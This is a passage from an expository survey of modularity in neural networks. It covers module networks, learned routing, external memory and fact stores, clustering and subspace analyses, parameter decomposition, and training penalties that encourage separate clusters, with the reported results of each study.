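The result was much worse with photographs and ordinary prose. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested module networks on two tasks. In NLVR2, the network decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. In DROP, it answers questions about a paragraph that require steps such as counting, sorting or subtraction.

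For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program counts the outputs of find[dogs] and of filter[black] applied to those dogs, then checks that the counts are equal. In one example with two dogs, only one of them black, the network correctly answered "false", but its find module had missed one of the dogs because it had merged finding with filtering. Someone reading the program would have believed that the network found both.

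To measure how common this was, Subramanian and colleagues supplied correct programs, so that they tested only the modules. Annotators drew boxes around what each module should return in 536 examples. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect match scores 1. But the highest attainable score here was 0.89, because the network could choose only among boxes an object detector had proposed.

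| Version of the network | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count module receives the picture's features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with find and filter first trained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each word also stripped of its context | 68.7% | 0.47 |

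The most accurate module network was the least faithful. Its count module was powerful enough to do the finding itself, so training put little pressure on the find module to learn its own job. A count module that only adds up probabilities cannot do the finding, but it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each as one object. The version in the third row was meant to correct this.

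Word representations also leaked information. Language models represent each word using the words around it, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include redness. A find module that receives it can locate red cars directly, leaving nothing for filter[red] to do. In one example, find[llamas] marked no llamas, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and none of the llamas in the picture were eating. After the researchers blanked out the other words, the module found the llamas.

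For the paragraphs, a module's score was the negative logarithm of the weight it put on the correct words, added up over the correct passages. Lower is better. Putting half the weight on a single correct passage scores 0.69, and putting one per cent there scores 4.6. Supervising the modules that look for numbers and dates cut the average score from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. The general find module also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6. In a version trained without example programs, removing a catch-all module that could answer directly from the text improved the score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered performance on the questions from 63.5 to 60.8.

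The CLEVR network did much better partly because its scenes were simpler and its measure was more lenient, checking only the centre of each region. The interface probably mattered as well. Each CLEVR module received a mask and picture features, but no part of the question. In the photograph network, a transformer had already mixed every box with the sentence and with the other boxes, so the features of a single box could carry information about all of them. A milder form of the same problem caused the stray background highlights in CLEVR, where a later module could compensate for an earlier one's imprecise output.

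Faithful modules did not reliably make the networks better at new problems. On the photographs, the least faithful network tended to perform best on unfamiliar kinds of program. But on the paragraphs, supervised modules raised performance from 32.3 to 78.3 when networks trained on questions about maximums were tested on questions about minimums. Researchers have kept the idea of checking intermediate steps as well as answers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), for example, defines an explanation's faithfulness in terms of the activations at each layer.

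### When the network must also choose the module

In a neural module network, the program decides which module runs. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, left that choice to training as well. They invented tasks whose correct division of labour they knew. In the simplest, each example contains two numbers and a label $c$ that selects one of $R$ rules, and each rule combines the numbers with its own coefficients:

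$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

A network with $R$ modules should give each rule its own module. Every module $m$ produces an answer $\hat{y}_m$ and the network adds these up, weighted by how strongly it activates each module:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{m=1}^{R} p_m\, \hat{y}_m$$

They compared four designs: an undivided network, a modular one that sets the weights $p_m$ from the whole input, a modular one that sets them from the label alone, and an ideal one in which they assigned one module to each rule by hand. They trained about 20,000 models, with 2 to 32 rules.

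Two of their measures separate faults that are easy to confuse. *Collapse* means that some modules go unused, and its worst-case form depends on the least active module. The second measure compares the modules with the rules they serve:

$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R}$$

Here $p(m)$ is a module's average share of the activity, and $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between modules and rules, which measures how far knowing the rule tells you the module. Both measures are 0 in the ideal network. For four rules and four modules, the formulas give:

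| Division of labour | Collapse $C_W$ | Lack of specialisation $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module idle, another serving two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributing equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row shows that using all the modules equally is no evidence that they specialise.

The ideal network performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The trained modular networks performed only slightly better than the undivided ones. They also collapsed and specialised poorly, and both problems grew with the number of rules. Setting the weights from the label alone helped somewhat but did not eliminate either problem.

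The modular networks that Mittal and colleagues trained could have represented the ideal solution, and every training step used fresh examples, so neither the design nor a shortage of data explains these failures. Gradient descent found other solutions instead. Mittal and colleagues concluded that networks need further pressure to specialise, such as penalties for uneven use of modules, though such penalties target collapse and do not necessarily improve specialisation.

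### How little contact do modules need?

The modules may fail to specialise because they exchange too much information. The task that Béna and Goodman gave their small networks tests this. Two modules of 25 units each receive a picture of a handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module only a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

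Three tests measured specialisation. The probing test trained a separate small network to read each digit from one module's activity, with the original trained network frozen. The ablation test trained one readout to recover both digits from both modules, then blanked out one module and recorded which digit was recovered less accurately. The correlation test held one digit fixed, varied the other and measured how much a module's activity changed. All three measures rose sharply only as the modularity score approached its maximum of 0.5.

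An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), gives clearer thresholds for modules of 100 units. Two of its measures began to rise only above a score of 0.49, when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections between the modules existed. That still left up to 100 connections in each direction to carry a one-bit message. A third measure, based on which weights the network needs to recognise each digit, rose substantially from a score of about 0.4. A designer relying on sparse wiring alone to produce separate functions would therefore have to remove almost all the connections between modules.

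The 2025 version identifies conditions that matter as much as the wiring. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits alone. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then gave a lot of information about the other. When the modules had separate outputs and the more confident one decided the answer, a single module often ended up making the decisions, so it had to know both digits.

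Specialisation also changed during a single run. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. If only one digit had appeared so far, both modules began to specialise in it, and the second module switched to its own digit later. An ablation at one moment could therefore show a module doing a job that it no longer does a few steps later. The exact thresholds may not carry over from these tiny networks, with one pair of modules, to larger ones, but the task was close to ideal for a clean division.

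### Controllers with an external memory

Another line of work separates a network's processing from its memory, as a computer does. In the Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2014, a *controller* network reads from and writes to a separate table of numbers. It can store a list in the table and read it back in order. The controller reads a weighted blend of all rows rather than a single row, so that the whole system can be trained by gradient descent, but this makes its memory access harder to follow. The Differentiable Neural Computer of 2016 added a record of the order in which the controller had written to the table.

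These designs take the data out of the controller's weights, but the controller still handles the data itself. A controller that learns to sort binary numbers may therefore depend on how those numbers are encoded. *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers* (Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters, 2021) describes the Neural Harvard Computer, which carries data and control signals in separate streams. Only an input module and an arithmetic unit handle the data. The controller receives control signals, such as the result of a comparison, and chooses which memory row to read and which operation the arithmetic unit applies. Each read or write goes to exactly one row. Gradient descent cannot train such all-or-nothing choices, so the researchers used an evolutionary method that tries random variations of the weights and moves towards the better ones.

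The system learned 11 algorithms, including search, sorting and arithmetic, on problems up to difficulty level 10. At level 1,000, all 15 training runs were perfect on seven of the algorithms. Sorting was the hardest, but 11 of the 15 runs solved every test problem, each of which took more than a million steps. The Differentiable Neural Computer was tested on eight of the tasks and did not reliably solve any of them at level 10. When the researchers placed it inside the new data and control streams and trained it by the same evolutionary method, it learned to copy and reverse lists at level 10 but failed at level 100. The separation may have helped, but the training method changed at the same time, and the redesigned memory accounted for much of the improvement.

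The strongest evidence that control had become independent of data came when Tanneberg and colleagues kept the trained controller unchanged and replaced the modules that handle data. A controller that had learned to sort binary numbers then sorted decimal ones. Another, trained on a box-pushing game, solved sliding puzzles and planned how a robot should rearrange stacks of boxes. None of the reused controllers made an error on any of the 11 training levels. One can also follow a run step by step. In the arithmetic task, for example, the controller used the memory as a stack, taking the top two numbers off and combining them.

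But the designers supplied much of this separation. They wrote the data modules by hand or trained them beforehand, and any replacement module has to offer the same number of operations. During training, the score counted how many steps applied the right operation to the right data, which amounts to supervising every intermediate step. The experiment shows that training can produce a controller for a known set of operations, but leaves open whether it would also discover the operations.

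### Language models that keep facts outside their weights

Recent work on language models has revived one part of this programme, removing data from the weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built a database of 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia, each stored as an entity, a relation and a value. They inserted a look-up into the training text wherever one of these facts occurred. To complete "Napoleon was born on", the model writes a query for Napoleon's date of birth, and the database returns the date.

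The training objective discourages memorisation. A language model normally learns to predict every token, or piece of a word. This one receives no training signal for the tokens that the database returns. If $V$ is the set of their positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The model therefore learns to request the date and to continue the sentence after it, but not to produce the date. Facts missed by the annotation remain ordinary training text.

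How much knowledge stayed in the weights? Zhao and colleagues compared a model of 382 million parameters with an ordinary model of the same size and training data:

| Model | Biographies: share of facts supported | Missing facts filled in correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| With database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| With database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

The fall from 31.9 to 12.8 per cent shows that the model uses the database. It is weak evidence that the weights do not store the facts, because an ordinary model that could memorise them scored only 14.0 per cent. The second test supports the separation more clearly, but the model still scored 38.5 per cent without the database, so it remembered or guessed many answers.

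A separate store should make it easy to delete a fact. In one test, removing invented authors' entries made the model behave as if it had never learned about them, with no loss of general ability. But that result is a single overall score, so an auditor can't use it to check whether a particular fact is gone or how it might come back. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, therefore tested the same 382-million-parameter model fact by fact. (Its designers now call it a "limited memory" model.) They asked each question with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off, which tests the weights alone.

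Across 12,228 tests, the model produced the deleted answer from its weights 0.11 per cent of the time. With retrieval on, it produced deleted answers 0.7 per cent of the time using the original database and 13.6 per cent of the time using databases that the researchers had filled with paraphrases. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the query matched a surviving entry for the seat of the US government, and the model answered "Washington, D.C." When a similar entry held a different value, the model could give a wrong answer instead, such as New York City.

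Even with every fact in place, the model gave exactly the right answer only about 33 per cent of the time on the paraphrase databases, so 13.6 per cent is roughly two fifths of its normal accuracy. The researchers had also set the retriever to return the closest entry even when nothing matched well, which probably left more answers correct. The 0.11 per cent figure may understate what the weights contain, because the test settings pushed the model towards making look-ups, and a failed look-up returns "unknown". The model might therefore hold a fact without stating it.

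*Co-LMLM* (2026) extends the approach from fixed entries to stretches of text and trains the model to decide when and how to retrieve them. In both designs, an auditor can read and edit the stored facts, but the model's weights still determine when to consult them and how to use them.

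## Do ordinary trained networks already contain modules?

Networks with designed modules often divide the work differently from how their designers intended. A network trained without designed modules might also divide its work among parts that nobody specified. To look for such parts, researchers first have to decide what a module would be made of. They have tried groups of units, sets of weights, subspaces, and components that add up to the weights, and whether they find modules depends a good deal on this choice.

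### Clusters in the wiring

The simplest approach looks only at connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a graph, with units as points and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the units into $k$ groups, $X_1$ to $X_k$, and tries to keep the *normalised cut* low:

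$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all links attached to its units, counting each internal link twice. Suppose two groups each have internal links with a total strength of 4, and the links between the groups have a total strength of 2. Each group then has a volume of 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, of which 2 leaves the group, so the n-cut is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's link strength that leaves it, here 20 per cent.

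Filan and colleagues used 12 groups. If links ignored the boundaries between equal groups, about 92 per cent of link strength would leave each group. But a clustering algorithm can find a somewhat better grouping even in a random network, especially one with a few very large weights. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the result and repeated this 50 or 100 times per network. The table converts their scores into the share that leaves each group:

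| Network | After training | Same weights, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| The same, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| The same, pruned and trained with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% |

Pruning deleted 90 per cent of the weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. Convolutional networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 slide small filters across an image, and each filter channel counts as one unit.

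The clusters in the fully connected networks are real, but they are far from being separate parts. These networks had lower cuts than all of their shuffled copies, even without pruning or dropout. In the unpruned networks, however, the difference was only about one percentage point, and more than four fifths of the link strength crossed between groups. ResNet-50's cut was half a point lower than those of all 100 of its shuffled copies, and the small convolutional networks were mostly no more clustered than their copies.

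This clustering seems to come from learning. Pruned networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels, which they could not learn, were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, whereas networks that memorised 3,000 such images were more clustered than theirs. Clustering relative to the shuffled copies was also stronger when a network had to add two different digits shown side by side than when both digits were the same. This is what one would expect if separate groups of units handled the two halves of the image.

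Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the clusters had any function. They ablated each cluster one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many clusters were highly important to accuracy. In VGG-16, ablating the typical cluster did more damage than ablating a random group, but in a smaller network trained on the CIFAR-10 images it did less.

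Clusters showed little sign of specialising in particular classes of image. In every network tested, ablating a cluster hurt the classes more evenly, on average, than ablating a random group of units. Hod and colleagues also generated an image to excite each cluster as strongly as possible. In most networks they could excite a cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the units in a cluster respond to related features. This evidence is weaker where they had formed the clusters from units with correlated activity, since such units should be easy to excite together. None of these tests identifies what a cluster does, and Hod and colleagues recommend them only for finding groups that deserve a closer look.

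Weights can also mislead about which parts interact. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a large effective weight in a language model can connect two features that never occur together in real text. A clustering algorithm would count that connection even though the model never uses it.

### The weights that one task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from a task and looked for the weights it needs. They trained a network, froze it, and then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. For weight $w_i$, the mask value $b_i$ is 1 with a probability set by an adjustable number $l_i$, and training minimises

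$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{subtask}}(w_1 b_1, w_2 b_2, \ldots) + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The first term preserves performance on the subtask, and the second removes weights the subtask doesn't need. The mask can't rescale weights, which limits its ability to build a new function from the network's existing parts.

One network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, with an extra input to select the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped most near the input and output and least in the middle layers, so there was some specialisation. With only the addition weights left, a feedforward network, which runs through its layers once, tended to add even when the input selected multiplication. An LSTM, a recurrent network that feeds its own values back in at each step, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

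A second experiment gave the network the same operation twice. It had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$, each modulo 100, with separate input and output units for the two sums. Csordás and colleagues found the weights needed for each sum and then tried the network with only those weights, and with everything except them:

| Weights kept in the feedforward network | $a+b$ correct | $c+d$ correct |
|---|---|---|
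| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those selected for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| All except those selected for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Only those selected for $c+d$ | 1% | 100% |
| All except those selected for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |

Guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. The network had learned addition twice, in two largely separate parts of the network. LSTMs did the same, even when they received the pairs one after the other and could have used a single adder for both.

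This is a clear double dissociation, but both sets of weights carry out the same operation. A double dissociation may therefore separate two jobs that differ only in where their inputs come from. The duplication also means that an auditor who has corrected one adder can't assume it is the only one in the network.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the duplication arises because reuse requires *routing*. A shared adder would need a way to receive the right pair of numbers and send the answer to the right place. In an ordinary network, the same weights must do both the routing and the arithmetic, and nothing in training encourages the two to separate. In the terms used for Carmantini and colleagues' network, training produced two operations because that was easier than producing one operation and the control to share it.

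Using the masks, Csordás and colleagues also found weights in image classifiers that mattered mainly for one class. Hod and colleagues mostly did not find this specialisation in their clusters of units. The results may differ because computations can share units without sharing weights. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires that several computations can use.

### Modules that cut across every unit

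If units are shared wires, a test that ablates whole units may miss modules even when they exist. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, make this argument and test it by searching for better places to cut. They take the vector $h$ of a layer's values and look for a matrix $Q$ that rearranges it into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

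The first block should serve function A and the second function B, while the third keeps the remainder. They allow three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the one before:

- A *permutation* only reorders the units, so each module is a set of whole units.
- An *orthogonal* matrix rotates the space, so each module is a subspace and the subspaces are perpendicular.
- A bounded *linear map* can also stretch and shear the space, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular. The bound limits the ratio between its largest and smallest stretching factors, since a map that stretches one direction enormously more than another is nearly impossible to undo accurately.

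If two units hold $a-b$ and $a+b$, a rotation is enough to put $a$ and $b$ on separate axes. A rotation can't do this if the units hold $a$ and $a+b$, because the directions that carry $a$ and $b$ are then 45 degrees apart and rotations preserve angles. Separating them takes a more general linear map, which recovers $b$ by subtracting the first unit from the second.

#### Searching for the map and testing it

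The clearest tests used recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks from neuroscience. Saha and colleagues compared two of these tasks. In "Anti", the network sees a stimulus and must respond in the opposite direction. In "DM1", it sees two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one.

They froze the network, recorded its activity on both tasks and trained $Q$ together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, to minimise

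$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_A(z_A),\, y^A\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f_B(z_B),\, y^B\big) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

where $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct answers and the last term enforces the limits on $Q$. The search thus rewards each block for containing enough information to do its own task. It does not directly punish a block for containing information about the other one.

The ablation test then ran the original network on new trials. At every time step, the researchers applied $Q$, set one block to zero, converted the result back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue. They scored the damage with a double dissociation index:

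$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the drops in accuracy that ablating each block causes on the task it is supposed to serve, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the collateral drops on the other task. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops.

In another of their experiments, networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal, and were right 87.2 per cent of the time on both. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8 per cent on motion and 83.6 per cent on colour. Ablating the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8 per cent on colour and 84.6 per cent on motion. Subtracting the worse side effect (0.036) from the weaker intended drop (0.314) gives an index of 0.278 for these averages. The scale runs to 1, but each judgement had only two possible answers,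 so a network reduced to guessing would lose only 0.372. The index is therefore about three quarters of the highest value one could reasonably expect.

#### What the recurrent networks showed

The results for Anti and DM1 depended on the function each unit applies to its total input. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU whose output is never negative, and tanh maps every total to a value between −1 and 1.

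| Level of the split | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating the units that seemed most specialised damaged other functions so much that the index was zero. Using a trained permutation to search for a better choice of units raised the index to only 0.08. A rotation of the same activation space revealed a double dissociation, and a linear map improved it. In the softplus network, ablating whole units already worked reasonably well. This may be because a softplus unit can be almost off, which makes the individual unit a natural boundary, whereas tanh is nearly linear around zero, which puts less pressure on subspaces to align with units.

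The networks that judged motion and colour also used tanh. They showed almost no dissociation after a rotation at any subspace size the researchers tried, but a linear map with 15 dimensions per subspace gave a dissociation of 0.277. An investigator who tested only units and rotations would therefore have concluded that the two judgements were inseparable.

When Saha and colleagues ablated the third block in the motion-and-colour networks, the remainder outside the two modules, accuracy fell to about 72 per cent on both tasks. Part of the computation is therefore shared or duplicated outside the modules, and a description of the two subspaces alone would omit it.

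#### Did the search find the modules or make them?

The search was trained to produce two blocks that served two tasks, so it is unsurprising that it did. But this training does not explain why ablating the blocks had separate effects on the network, which the search had left unchanged.

The ablation test is harder to pass than a test of whether information can be read from a network. In the motion-and-colour networks, a standard regression method found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well ($R^2$ of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

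Saha and colleagues ran several controls. For each learned map, they generated 100 random maps with the same stretching factors but different orientations. They also repeated the search after shuffling the correct answers. In this comparison, the average index was 0.261 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for the maps trained on shuffled answers. Flexibility alone therefore does not produce the dissociation.

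The most informative control used tasks that should overlap with DM1 because they require the same comparison. One added a delay between the stimuli, and another added a set of stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for DM1 against either task never exceeded 0.052, so the method does not separate every pair of tasks it is given.

A remaining weakness is that, during the search, the researchers saved the version of the map that did best on a rough estimate of the selective accuracy drops, which is close to what the final test measures. The final test did use new trials, and this selection did not guarantee a better score. The linear search in the softplus network started from the learned rotation and still ended up with a slightly lower score. But the controls cannot show that the map found is the only good one, or that the blocks function as units in any further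 sense. Zeroing a subspace can also push a network into states that it never reaches by itself. The evidence would be stronger if a map found with two tasks correctly predicted which of the other nine tasks each ablation would impair.

#### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also applied the three levels to pretrained models. They trained maps to separate an image's content from its artistic style, and a sentence's meaning from its grammar. In their abstract, they say these functions dissociate under ablation, but the tests they report measure retrieval. They look up an item's nearest neighbours in each subspace and check what those neighbours share with it.

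The test on the image model Swin-Base used 10,000 pictures, made by rendering 100 scenes in 100 styles. After a linear map, a picture's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace included 16 times as many pictures of the same style as its 99 nearest neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and about 1 after a permutation. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the grammar subspace was much better than the meaning subspace at retrieving sentences with the same structure after a rotation or a linear map, but no better after a permutation. Random labels again removed the effect in the image model. The method also failed, as it should, to separate a digit's exact content from its category.

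These results support a claim about data, namely that content and style, or meaning and grammar, occupy directions that one can read separately. They do not show that the model has separate operations for them, because nobody removed a subspace and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. The motion and colour directions that predicted well but hardly mattered when removed show that a direction can be readable even if the model hardly depends on it. Saha and colleagues propose a behavioural test as the next step, such as checking whether removing the content subspace harms object recognition but spares judgements of texture.

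### Splitting the weights into components

The weights determine how the values held in a subspace change. Since 2025, a line of research called *parameter decomposition* has looked for operations in the weights directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into components that add up to the original. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. The method estimated which components mattered most for an input, ran the network with only those, and trained them to reproduce the original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced that selection step with tests of random partial ablations.

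Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the weights that convert words to and from vectors. They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W x \approx \sum_c U_c\,(V_c \cdot x)$$

Each *subcomponent* measures how far the input $x$ points along the direction $V_c$ and outputs the direction $U_c$ scaled by that amount. Both directions can involve every unit. A separate neural network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, from 0 to 1. Training then ablates the unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly, and penalises any resulting change in the output.

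The result of an ablation test can depend on which components are removed together. Suppose one component adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so deleting everything that seems unimportant at once could make both look unused. Removing only one would show that the network uses them. Csordás and colleagues' masks pass only the easier test, because they delete all the other weights together. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to be preserved under any combination of ablations, and they train against combinations chosen to change it as much as possible.

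The decomposition produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1 per cent) at each position. Many had a recognisable role. Subcomponents in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so inspecting one head at a time would have shown only pieces of an operation. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the model to edit by hand how it predicts emotions, which tests that understanding as well as the decomposition.

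The fit is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents marked as important, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The search for harmful ablations also found much worse ones the longer it ran. After 20 steps, the output differed moderately from the original (a divergence of 0.83), but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. They argue that a faithful decomposition need not survive every possible attack, which leaves open how much failure is acceptable. They also saw signs that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one for positive inputs and one for negative, like the single unit that stood for French and dogs.

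The method also does not identify what in the model selects which subcomponents to use. The second network predicts when each one is needed, but that network is itself trained and is not part of the model under study. An auditor therefore gets only a list of candidate operations and predictions of when they matter.

A decomposition can also show structure that the original model doesn't have. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. It warns that when the data use so little of a model, training can create a new, smaller computation in the unused components. The decomposition may then reproduce the output without describing the original model.

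The largest model on which such a method has worked appears to be the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). It is more than a hundred times the size of Bushnaq and colleagues' model, but the objective used on it concerns one weight matrix at a time. The same paper trained a single importance function for a whole model only with GPT-2 small. The matrices of a large model can therefore be split, but nobody seems to have divided a whole model of that size into operations and shown how they work together.

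### A new case for single units

Some researchers now think the field gave up on units too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that much of the classic evidence for superposition was misread, and that weak tools and older designs made units look harder to interpret than they are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise find that the hidden units of language models are sparse, can be described concisely, and respond in ways that can be predicted.

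Part of the change comes from asking what a unit writes instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the unit promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases sampled, units contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

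This weakens the assumption that units in large models are generally unreadable, though it does not contradict the results from the tanh networks, where the units and tasks were quite different. It is weaker evidence that these models contain modules. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, although most of those units represent related concepts. An investigator may therefore be able to read every unit involved in recalling a fact and still find no small group responsible for it.

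## Can training put operations in known places?

Some researchers try to influence where operations end up during training, rather than searching a trained network for modules. One approach adds a penalty to the training objective to favour separate groups of units over a mixture. Another controls which weights can learn from which examples.

### Penalising connections between groups

Filan and colleagues, who measured clusters in the wiring of trained networks, also tried to produce such clusters. They either penalised unclustered wiring during training or started from weights that already formed clusters. In fully connected networks, both methods produced clearer clusters with little loss of accuracy.

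Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler measure that applies to one weight matrix at a time. They assign every input unit and every output unit of the matrix to one of $k$ clusters. The clusterability score is the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

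Take a matrix that connects four units to four others, with the first two units of each layer in one cluster and the last two in another:

$$W = \left(\begin{array}{cc|cc} 3 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ \hline 0 & 1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 & 3 \end{array}\right)$$

The squared weights add up to 15 in the top-left block, 15 in the bottom-right block, and 4 between clusters, so the score is 30/34, or about 0.88. If all weights were the same size, the score would be $1/k$, which is 0.5 here.

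Ordinary training leaves networks close to that chance level. When Golechha and colleagues divided a network trained on CIFAR-10 images into two clusters, it scored only about 0.6. The language model Pythia-70m also scored 0.60 with two clusters, and 0.24 with four, slightly below the chance level of 0.25.

To raise the score, they subtract it from the usual training loss, multiplied by a constant:

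$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

The clusters are arbitrary, consecutive blocks of equal size, because starting from clusters found in the network gave no lasting advantage. An inspector therefore knows where the modules are before training begins. Two passes through the fine-tuning data raised Pythia-70m's score to 0.98 with two clusters and 0.97 with four.

These scores make the clusters look more separate than they are, because the formula squares the weights. With two clusters and a score of 0.98, a typical weight between clusters is still about an eighth the size of one within a cluster. The score can also rise while the connections between clusters stay the same. In the example, doubling all the weights inside the two blocks raises it from 0.88 to 0.97.

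#### Do the clusters specialise?

Golechha and colleagues tested whether each cluster was sufficient for a task by leaving only that cluster on, and whether it was necessary by switching only that cluster off. In the CIFAR-10 network, one of the four clusters was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But the network trained without the penalty showed similar specialisation, so the penalty does not explain it. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-1B on chemistry questions, they found hardly any specialisation by question type, with or without the penalty.

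The results for GPT-2 small are harder to interpret because Golechha and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of them. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and applied the penalty to its feedforward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. According to the introduction, a single cluster usually cannot handle an example alone in either version of the model. According to an appendix, three of the four clusters in the penalised model could often each handle an example alone, while about 30 per cent of examples in the ordinary model needed several clusters. Neither account supports specialisation, since single clusters usually fail in the first and most of the penalised model's clusters can often do the same job in the second.

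In the networks of Béna and Goodman, separate wiring did not produce separate functions. A one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 gave a similar result. The penalty fully divided every component into clusters, but the transformer still solved the task, apparently by the same method as an ordinary network, which represents numbers using sines and cosines.

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. A *circuit* is the subset of a network's units and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Golechha and colleagues pruned weights while preserving performance on one class of image, then counted the weights that remained. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 per cent more weights than those in the clustered one on CIFAR-10, and about 38 per cent more on handwritten digits. Part of the difference probably follows directly from the penalty, which had already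 shrunk most of the connections between clusters. An inspector still has fewer weights to read, even if nobody can say in advance what any cluster does.

### Charging for the length of connections

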